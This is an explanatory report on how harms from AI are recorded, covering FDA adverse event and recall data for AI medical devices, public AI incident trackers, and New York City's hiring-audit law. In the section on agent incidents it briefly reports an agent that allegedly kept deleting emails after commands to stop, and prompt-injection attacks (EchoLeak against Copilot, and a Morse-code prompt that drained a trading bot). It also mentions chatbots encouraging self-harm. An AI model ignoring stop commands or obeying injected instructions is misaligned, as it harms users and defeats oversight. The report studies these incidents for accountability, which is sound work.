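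Reports on AI devices are hard to find in regulators' databases. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a search of several of them. The standard names for device types have no codes specific to AI, and automated language processing wasn't accurate enough, so the researchers had to screen records by hand and examine samples where there were too many. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports on stand-alone medical software among 5.1 million MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. Not all of that software used AI, and the count leaves out AI built into scanners and other equipment.

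Keyword searches of the free text can count events that did not happen. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (2026), a study of devices for treating heart rhythm problems, acknowledges this problem. A search for "stroke" will also count a report stating that the patient did not have one. Similarly, a search for an AI device's missed findings could count a report that there were "no missed findings."

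### Late and vague reports across all devices

Two studies in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, examined reporting for all kinds of medical devices. Their figures can't be read as rates for AI devices, but makers of AI devices report through the same system.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. It compares the date each company said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. Companies filed 71.0 percent of the reports within 30 days, 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. The other 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates.

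BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens with a count of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline. That total combines about 600,000 reports that were certainly late with 685,094 whose timing cannot be determined. The true share of late reports is between 13.5 and 29 percent, depending on how many of the 685,094 were late.

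Late reports included 1,004 deaths, 198,051 injuries and 401,442 malfunctions, or about 7, 13 and 14 percent of all reports of each kind, so companies seem to have reported deaths more promptly than other events. Among reports with valid dates, however, 22.4 percent of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those for low-risk ones. The delays matter because the FDA relies on these reports, which are the most common trigger for its safety communications about devices, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025).

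Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. The companies with the most late reports included BD, Medtronic and Abbott, and the products included infusion pumps and glucose monitors. BD disputes the implication that it held back complaints. Its spokesperson, Troy Kirkpatrick, told MedTech Dive that the reports came from a review of 2 million service records, going back to 2018, that the company did after a March 2020 inspection. If so, many of BD's late reports are a sign that the inspection worked. Still, the incidents were already in BD's files, and for months or years doctors could not find them in MAUDE.

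Everhart's team could not tell why companies reported late or whether patients came to harm as a result. They also had to rely on dates supplied by the manufacturers, so a late report could appear to be on time if the company recorded a later notification date. They recommend that the FDA require the notification date on electronic reports, send warning letters and consider publishing a list of companies with many late reports. They argue that the deadline is feasible because most reports arrive on time.

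The other study, published in November 2026, looked at summary reports, in which a company describes many events in one filing. Under an earlier program, companies could send the FDA quarterly spreadsheets that the public couldn't see, and KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that these covered more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017. The FDA ended that program in 2019. It kept a voluntary program for malfunctions, which makes the reports public and excludes deaths and serious injuries. The agency argued that this frees staff to concentrate on the worst risks, according to Medical Device Network.

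The new study found that the FDA had also kept granting exemptions that it never made public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), an article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports the study's main results. Companies described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem" in 57 percent of the summary reports and chose "insufficient information" for the device problem in 38 percent. The first code can be accurate, since a patient may suffer a complication when nothing is wrong with the device, but the second gives researchers no information about the device problem.

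Companies also wrongly described 11 percent of the reports as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. If a filing covers 40 malfunctions and the company enters "1" as the number of events, the total will be 39 short. A researcher who counts filings instead of events will get the same undercount even when the company enters the correct number.

### Monitoring devices in use

MAUDE is passive, meaning the FDA waits for reports to arrive. In an editorial alongside Everhart's study, other researchers called for active surveillance using data from routine care, and Lin's team suggested linking monitoring to electronic health records. Active surveillance would fix the main weakness of adverse event reports for AI diagnostic software, because nobody would need to suspect the software in a particular case.

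Suppose a group of hospitals confirms 500 cases of pneumonia in the months before a software update and 500 in the months after. If the software flagged 450 of the first group and 400 of the second, its sensitivity has dropped from 90 to 80 percent. The hospitals could then compare patients with and without COPD and find the fault in version 2.3. The confirmed cases also provide a denominator, which MAUDE lacks. This method would still miss patients whose pneumonia no doctor diagnosed.

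The FDA's contract with ECRI, a health care safety nonprofit, is a step in this direction. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work at a conference on November 18, 2026. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help it develop a way to measure AI devices' performance over time in clinical use. Separately, it has extended its existing network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports. The network gives hospitals another place to report problems, but it still depends on somebody noticing the failure.

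Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides. Even if a clinician glances at every X-ray that an AI tool has interpreted, the hospital has to audit the reviewers to learn how often they catch serious errors. He wants hospitals to decide in advance who is authorized to take a device offline. He gave no timetable or value for the FDA contract and named no participating hospitals.

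## Whether gaps in the evidence predict recalls

When a company's public record includes no clinical study of its device, the device may be poor or the record may be incomplete. Recall rates can help distinguish the two. If companies recalled devices without a reported study more often than comparable devices with one, hospitals could learn something about safety from the gap, but if the rates were the same, the gap would mainly be a disclosure problem. Two research teams compared the rates and found more recalls among devices with gaps in their records, though it is much less clear that the gaps explain the difference.

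### Early recalls and public companies

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent), often more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these.

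Lee's team then sorted the devices by whether their FDA summaries reported no validation, a retrospective test or a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before or after the start of 2020. A device would count as having no validation if the company ran a study but left it out of the summary.

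The team also found that 43.4 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. They suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI. However, when most devices in a group are new, most of their recalls will be early. The team's survival curve, which allows for different lengths of follow-up, is a better guide. It shows that 3.4 percent of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5 percent within three and 8.2 percent within five. The first year was still the riskiest, with about twice the yearly recall rate of the next two.

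Publicly traded companies made 53.2 percent of the devices but accounted for 91.8 percent of the recalls. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall that private companies' devices had, a larger difference than the one between devices with and without validation. Lee's team suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products quickly, though they call for more research. A simpler explanation is that the big makers of scanners and ultrasound machines are publicly traded, and their products are widely used in hospitals. The analysis did not adjust for sales or hardware.

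A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Counts of recalled devices vary between studies. Ren's team counted 43 recalled devices among 903 at the end of August 2024, while Lee's team counted 60 among 950 less than three months later. The extra devices and weeks are unlikely to account for the 17 additional recalled devices, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

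### Three groups of devices

Ren and colleagues compared recall rates across Windecker's three groups of devices.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled devices | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Documents state there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not specified | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices with missing study information had almost the same recall rate as devices with no study, and both rates were about three times the rate for devices with a study. This would make sense if most companies that didn't mention a study hadn't done one. But the rates aren't adjusted for time on the market or product type.

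Ren's team therefore modeled the time from authorization to recall. The probability that a company has recalled a device by time *t* is:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^α × e^η)

This is a Weibull model, a standard way to describe the time until an event, here a recall. The scale λ sets how quickly recalls accumulate. The risk of recall rises with age if the shape α is above 1, falls if it is below 1 and stays constant if it is exactly 1. The term η is the sum of the device's characteristics, each multiplied by a coefficient. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a hazard ratio, the factor by which that characteristic multiplies the rate of recall at every age.

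For a radiology product that combines software with hardware, has a reported clinical study and has no reported problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year is 3.69 percent. If missing information about a study multiplies the hazard by 1.39, the risk becomes 1 − (1 − 0.0369)^1.39, or about 5.1 percent. The team reports 5.40 percent because they took the median of many simulated results rather than using a single ratio. For a device reported to have no study, they estimate 4.91 percent. The 95 percent credible intervals largely overlap, running from about 1 to 13 percent with a reported study and from about 2 to 19 percent where the information is missing.

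### From a threefold difference to 1.39

Before adjustment, the recall rate for devices with missing information was 2.8 times the rate for devices with a study, but the adjusted hazard ratio was only 1.39, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. If the model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that range. The range includes 1, so the data are compatible with no increase.

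Ren's team still call this an increased risk because they used a looser threshold than a 95 percent interval. They drew 5,000 simulated values of each hazard ratio and counted a factor as raising the risk if at least 80 percent of the values were above 1. This allows up to a one in five chance that the factor makes no difference or lowers the risk. A 95 percent interval lies entirely above 1 only if at least 97.5 percent of the values do.

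Eleven factors met the 80 percent rule in one direction or the other, but the 95 percent interval excluded 1 for only two of them. Missing study information had the smallest hazard ratio of the eight factors that raised the risk, although it is called "one of the most significant factors" in the paper's discussion. Reported temperature problems also met the rule as a protective factor, based on ten devices, one of which was recalled. Devices with an explicit statement that there was no study had the highest raw recall rate, but that factor is not among the eleven.

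The ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.39 partly because the model adjusts for other characteristics, and partly because it assumes that most of its 30 or more factors matter little and so pulls weak estimates toward 1. That assumption is sensible with only 43 recalled devices, because chance patterns would otherwise look like findings. But it means the size of the drop doesn't measure how much other differences between the devices explain.

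### Hardware, use and timing

Hardware had the strongest association with recalls. Companies recalled 29 of the 239 products that combine software with a physical device (12.1 percent) and 14 of the 664 that are software alone (2.1 percent). The adjusted hazard ratio was 4.45, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. Many hardware faults, like the probe handle fault in Lin's data, have nothing to do with AI. If hardware products are also less likely to have a reported study, missing studies will appear to predict recalls even if they have no effect.

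By a rough calculation, hardware alone could explain the whole raw difference only if about 216 of the 239 hardware products (90 percent) were among the 398 devices without a reported study. Among all devices, 44 percent had no reported study. The paper's main tables don't show how many hardware products lacked a study, but 90 percent seems high, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

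Differences in how widely devices are used could also explain part of the gap. In Lee's data, the average recall of a device without reported validation covered 12,193 units, compared with 6,523 for the others, which may mean that devices without validation were more common. But these averages are unreliable because a few very large recalls dominate them.

Another weakness in Ren's model is that it records whether anyone had reported a given type of problem with a device by August 2024, but not whether the report came before the recall. Some reports may therefore be a result of the recall. European field safety notices are even harder to treat as predictors, since the corrective action in a notice may be the same one that the FDA lists as a recall. The hazard ratio of 4.28 for devices with only a European notice is therefore not surprising. For a device with only a European notice, a usage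 problem and no clinical study, the model estimates a 48.8 percent chance of a recall within a year, with an interval from 10 to 98 percent.

Including these reports could also make missing evidence look less important than it is. If poor testing leads to malfunctions and malfunctions lead to recalls, then holding malfunctions constant removes part of the effect of poor testing. The true hazard ratio for missing evidence could therefore be higher than 1.39. A model limited to information available on the day of authorization would avoid both problems.

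### Which recalls a study could have prevented

A clinical performance study can show that software misses tumors, but it is unlikely to reveal that a handle will crack after two years. If missing studies make recalls more likely, the effect should therefore be strongest for recalls over accuracy. If missing studies predict recalls for cracked handles just as well, they are probably a marker for something else, such as the type of product. Both teams modeled recalls of any kind, so neither tested this. Lee's team had already sorted the recalls by cause and could run the test, although some categories are small, with only 14 recalls for physical hazards.

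In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) found 162 recalls among 878 AI devices authorized between 1997 and March 2024. Manufacturers attributed 68 of the recalls (42 percent) to software design and 13 (8 percent) to device design. They were still investigating another 37 (23 percent).

Adding the other software causes brings the total to 46 percent, compared with 9 percent of recalls for all 510(k) devices. That comparison is not very informative, because many 510(k) devices contain no software. Chen's team assembled a group of software-related devices, for which the share was 39 percent. But they built that group partly by searching recall records for the word "software", which pushes its share up, so the real difference between AI devices and other software devices is uncertain.

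The FDA's "software design" category, like the software category in Lin's study, is too broad to show whether a clinical study would have helped, and the FDA's list of causes has no category for faulty training data. The manufacturer analyzes the cause, and the FDA checks whether the explanation makes sense.

Ren's team writes in its abstract that "use-related deviations most often triggered recalls", but manufacturers in Chen's study attributed only 2 of 162 recalls to use error. The two findings measure different things. Ren's team counted 12 recalled devices for which someone had at some point reported a usage problem, which doesn't establish that the problem caused the recall. Manufacturers may describe a confusing interface as a design fault, which it arguably is.

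### What a recall signifies

Even a perfect predictor of recalls would not necessarily predict harm. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, a recall doesn't always require people to stop using the device. KFF Health News' *Unpacking the FDA's Non-Recall Recalls* describes how the agency and manufacturers routinely let hospitals keep using equipment that the government considers dangerous. At the other extreme, some recalls are only corrections, which the FDA defines to include relabeling and inspection.

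Recalls also depend on companies choosing to start them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) that manufacturers had voluntarily started all 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. The FDA can order a recall, but it has done so only four times, most recently in 1992, according to ProPublica. A long recall history, like a long list of adverse event reports, can therefore be a sign of a diligent company. AI makers can also issue software updates without labeling them as recalls, and Lee's team could not count those updates.

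The best evidence that recalls are not a simple measure of weak testing comes from a study of medical devices of all kinds. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the US market between 2008 and 2017. Devices with premarket approval, which requires clinical trials, had 2.74 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. For the most serious class of recall, the ratio was 7.30. Ren's team cite this study in support of their hypothesis because 510(k) devices made up most of the recalls, but those devices accounted for 97 percent of the recalls and 99 percent of the devices studied.

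Dubin's result shows that differences in inherent risk and scrutiny can outweigh any benefit of better evidence, not that trials are useless. Premarket approval is for the most dangerous devices, such as pacemakers, and the FDA more often requires follow-up studies of them, so more can go wrong and more people are looking for problems. A fair test has to compare similar products under similar scrutiny. Dubin's team call recall a "surrogate end point" and give examples of harm it missed, including harm from Essure, a sterilization implant that the manufacturer withdrew without a formal recall.

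AI devices do not have an unusually high recall rate overall. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 11.07 percent of all 510(k) devices cleared between 2008 and 2023. However, half of those devices had been on the market for at least 9.6 years, much longer than most AI devices.

### Whether better prediction is possible

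Public filings can help predict recalls when there are enough of them to study. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices of all kinds, 4,007 of which were recalled. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls in total were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. The study did not test clinical evidence, but a researcher could add the same predicate information to a model of AI devices.

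Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026), in *PROACTIVE-AI*, report much stronger results for AI devices alone. Their model, trained on filing data and recalls, achieved an AUC of 0.96 on devices it had not seen, meaning a 96% chance of ranking a randomly chosen recalled device as riskier than a randomly chosen device without a recall. The most influential feature was the number of patients in clinical trials, which they present as independent support for Lee's findings.

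There are good reasons to doubt both claims. The records of recalled devices came from one dataset and those of other devices from another with a different structure, and the team used a language model to fill in missing values, mainly for the recalled devices. The prediction model may therefore have learned to recognize which dataset a record came from. The recall data also came from Lee's team, so the support is not independent. The test set had only about 12 recalled devices.

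Software-only products would give the cleanest available comparison, because hardware faults can't cause their recalls. Companies had recalled only 14 of those in Ren's sample. Suppose half of the 664 products had a reported study. If missing evidence doubled the risk of recall, the expected split would be about 9 recalls among products without a study to 5 among those with one. If missing evidence had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction about one time in five, so a real doubling of the risk would be hard to distinguish from luck.

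## How incidents get into public AI incident trackers

The FDA requires medical device manufacturers to report harm. For most other uses of AI, such as chatbots, voice cloning and hiring software, no regulator keeps a public equivalent of the FDA's MAUDE database. The public record consists mainly of incident trackers, which volunteers and software build from news reports, so an incident can be missed at many stages before it reaches a list.

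### Who runs the trackers and what they count

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) describes starting work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, using aviation's accident records as the model. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor directs, now runs the database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it documents an incident. The database's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

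The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, if a company's AI program leaks employee data because of a problem with ordinary access controls, the leak is out of scope.

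Under AIID's rule on near misses, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. AIID therefore has few records of built-in safeguards that worked.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository covers more. An independent initiative, also called AIAAIC, publishes it as a Google Sheet, and it too accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public as "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". The repository also includes controversies, such as disputes over misleading marketing. In September 2024 it had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, while AIID had 759 incidents, according to *Standardised schema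 and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

The largest tracker, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, does not yet take public submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an event. Two OpenAI language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. A third model writes the title, the summary and fields such as country and severity.

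The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to such harm. In early December 2026, its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined, roughly twelve times AIID's total. Much of the difference comes from what the monitor counts. Eleven of its 17 newest entries were hazards, including a warning from the head of MI6, Tesla's plan for worldwide self-driving by 2027, and a $10 million fund for protecting cryptocurrency from AI. Two entries covered the same fall in the price of bitcoin.

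The labels can also be wrong. One of those entries concerns an 81-year-old man in Taiwan whom a scammer targeted with AI-generated images. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money. The monitor's software labeled this an incident, but the OECD's definition requires actual harm, so "hazard" would fit better. AIID would count it as an incident because its definition includes near harms.

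### Six filters

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the path into a tracker as a funnel with six filters. The table applies the funnel to two kinds of incident that they expect to have very different chances of getting through.

| Filter | What has to happen | A robotaxi kills a pedestrian | A credit model penalizes certain postcodes |
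|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | Witnesses see it | Applicants see only a refusal |
| Attribution | Somebody recognizes the role of AI | The car has no driver | Applicants may not know that a model decided |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record that survives | Police and the company open files | The bank files each refusal separately |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A regulator investigates | The bank has reasons to stay quiet |
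| Capture | The tracker picks up the report | Major outlets cover the crash | Any coverage is local and not in English |
| Scope | The event fits the tracker's definition | It clearly does | Editors may find no single event |

The chances of passing each filter multiply. If one kind of incident has a 0.9 chance of getting through each of the six filters after passing the earlier ones, its chance of reaching the tracker is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. If the chance at each filter is 0.5, the overall chance is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent.

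Suppose the first kind of harm happens 100 times in a year and the second 1,000 times. The tracker will contain about 53 incidents of the first kind and 16 of the second, so the rarer harm will rank first, with more than three times as many incidents. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the counts can't simply be corrected.

Counts can also rise without any increase in harm. For example, if newspapers take an interest in the second kind of harm and one of its six probabilities rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the tracker will show 28 incidents instead of 16.

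### What studies of the trackers found

Agarwal and Nene compared AIID with AIAAIC in May 2024 and found only six fields in common: an identifier, title, description, date, deployer and developer. AIAAIC recorded the country and sector but not who was harmed, and AIID did the reverse, so a reader could not learn from either one which countries' patients AI had harmed. Neither had a field for an incident's severity, its cause or the software version. AIID now has a field for the systems involved, but Atherton and McGregor still warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

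The most serious gap is the cause of an incident, and adding a field for it would not be enough. AIID's editors have used a separate scheme to classify technical causes, but they have to infer those causes from public reports. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues treat uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm as unavoidable. Their example is two crashes involving the same model of autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the software misread a stop sign. A classification without that context could record both as the same failure.

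Agarwal and Nene also list AIAAIC entries that they consider misclassified, including smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data center, industrial waste from a Microsoft data center, and a copyright lawsuit over OpenAI's training data. The criticism is only partly fair. AIAAIC aims to cover controversies and environmental damage, so the first two entries fit its scope. The lawsuit may even fit the OECD's current definition, which covers breaches of intellectual property law arising from the development of AI. The entries mostly show that two trackers can classify the same event differently without either classification being wrong, which is a problem for anyone who adds their counts together.

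The records also concentrate on one country and a few companies. The United States accounted for 424 of AIAAIC's 905 incidents in May 2024, compared with 53 for China and 21 for India. In AIID, Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise were the deployers in up to 156 of 657 incidents, or about 24 percent. These companies have many users and English-language newspapers follow them closely, so their share of the incidents doesn't show whether their products are worse than others.

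Four named individuals had contributed about half of AIID's incidents by May 2024. The group of contributors has since grown. By the time of Mengesha's study, 123 named contributors had submitted 4,932 of the 5,866 reports, but most of them send in stories they happen to come across.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) present the largest close reading of such incidents for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They combined AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is compiled by software and defines incidents more broadly. Two people coded each incident for who was harmed, the kind of harm, and what went wrong. Malicious use, mostly deepfakes, was the most common failure, with 198 occurrences. Hallucination, in which a system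 presents false information as fact, occurred 56 times. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system.

The authors concede that the press may overreport sensational events such as deepfakes, and that people hide unauthorized use of AI at work or school. Recorded cases of malicious use outnumber hallucinations by about 3.5 to 1, so if malicious use is four times as likely as a hallucination to reach a tracker, hallucinations are actually more common. A deepfake victim usually finds out, but someone who acts on a chatbot's false answer may never learn that it was false.

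Their data have two other limits. Both trackers record single events, so harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking, hardly appear. And when a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the coders treated the advice as wrong. This is a defensible way to study what could go wrong, but it makes the 499 incidents a poor measure of how much harm people suffered.

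### What trackers can't see in agent incidents

Reports that leave out an incident's cause are a bigger problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need three kinds of information: logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation that includes its exact version and recent changes, and details of the tools it used. News reports rarely contain any of this. Much of it is private or commercially sensitive, and only the developer or the company running the agent has it.

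AIID has an entry for an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta AI researcher's emails despite commands to stop. The logs would show whether those commands reached the model. If they didn't, the fault is in the software around the model, and an engineer could fix it without changing the model. If the model received the commands and carried on, the fault is in the model and could appear in every product that uses it.

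EchoLeak is a better documented case. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues tried to work out the cause from public advisories. They could tell that Copilot's defenses had failed to catch the email, but not how the defenses worked or whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own. AIID normally wouldn't count a flaw like this as an incident, because its rules don't treat a security demonstration without real exploitation as a harm.

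Delay makes the problem worse, because a journalist who hears about an incident three months later may be asking for records that no longer exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default. Ezell's team recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs more time.

### What trackers do well

Trackers are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, because one documented case is enough. One AIID entry describes a person who reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot linked to the Grok chatbot transfer $200,000 in tokens. A company building a similar bot can test for this attack without knowing how often it happens.

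They also collect cases for closer study. Court filings with invented citations are especially useful, since judges' orders are public and often explain how the error reached the court. Li's team found that in these cases the system had usually made up a source and the lawyer hadn't checked it. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) proposes linking past incidents to current deployments so that organizations can act before the same thing happens to them.

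Most importantly, trackers record events that nobody has a legal duty to report. AI-specific reporting duties in Europe and California cover only the most serious cases, and no law requires a report when scammers use a fake image of a missing puppy to collect money for vet bills. Trackers sometimes cover regulated products too. In mid-2026, AIID added an allegation that an AI-enabled navigation system had contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery three years earlier.

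### Whether rising counts mean rising danger

AIID added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July. The increase may partly reflect AI becoming more dangerous, but the editors had also been searching Balkan news for incidents they had missed. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backward through the local press. The batch also includes an alleged wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

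The OECD's monitor can record the same event several times, because its software adds articles to an event for only four days and later stories often become new entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

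A third explanation is growth in use. Mengesha's team estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, even though the share of such responses fell from 60 to 33 percent. Someone worried about the number of people at risk would therefore be right to think things were getting worse.

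These estimates are rough. The estimated improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, and Mengesha's team applied those results to every chatbot on the market. If other companies' products improved more slowly, the real decline in harm per conversation was smaller. In the team's simulations, which allowed for uncertainty, use rose and harm per conversation fell 59 percent of the time, both rose 10 percent of the time, and the rest were inconclusive.

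Using shares of news coverage instead of counts doesn't necessarily help. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about product launches. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks how the shares of coverage given to 14 themes change. Because the shares add up to 100 percent, a surge of stories about deepfakes would make privacy problems appear to decline.

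A constant bias distorts trends less than rankings. If a tracker always catches 2 percent of the cases of a certain harm, a doubled count means the cases have doubled. But the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024, AIID's editors change what they search for, and journalists lose interest in harms that are no longer new. If the share of cases caught changes, the count could stay flat while the harm grows, or rise faster than the harm does.

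### Proposals for a common format

A shared format would make the trackers' fields compatible. Agarwal and Nene propose a schema of 30 fields, including severity, cause, software version and separate entries for eight types of harm, with the submitter's details hidden from the public. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws, and the OECD is developing a public submission process that will use them. According to McGregor, the OECD framework also prompted work on incident standards at the technical standards bodies ETSI and ISO. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and create a path to federal reporting.

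If trackers used common fields, researchers could merge them, remove duplicates and use the overlap between two trackers to estimate how many incidents both had missed. Carnegie Mellon University (2026), in slides for a government workshop, suggests going further and linking incident reports to the registries that some governments keep of the AI systems they use. This would connect incidents to systems much like the linkage key that connects the FDA's databases.

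Even with a better form, a volunteer working from a newspaper article would have to guess the cause and version or leave those fields blank. The companies usually know more, but McGregor argues that they avoid writing these details down because a detailed account of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor suggests that governments start by collecting reports of security incidents, because companies are already used to sharing information about them and the politics are easier.

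## What happens when companies file the records themselves

Companies hold details that news reports rarely contain, so an obvious remedy is to make them file the records themselves. New York City has tried this with hiring software, the European Union with online platforms' moderation decisions (many of them made by AI), and the US road safety regulator with automated vehicles. All three systems have produced records that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. But companies decide much of what the records contain, and in New York they also decide whether the law applies to them.

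### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year they must hire an independent auditor to check the tool for racial and gender bias, and post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

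The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8 for women. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if it publishes a very low ratio.

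The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives its score 40 percent of the weight and the interview 30 percent, and the other reverses those figures. Only the first has to commission an audit, and applicants can't tell which employer that is.

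In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Even among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers did not call the rest violators. An employer with nothing on its website might not use automated tools, might have concluded that its tool was out of scope, or might send its notices by email. It might also never have heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and hidden the results. The researchers couldn't distinguish the legal explanations from the illegal ones by searching websites, a situation they call "null compliance". They could therefore count the employers that had visibly complied, but not the ones that had broken the law.

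Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit, emailed employers to check for anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York.

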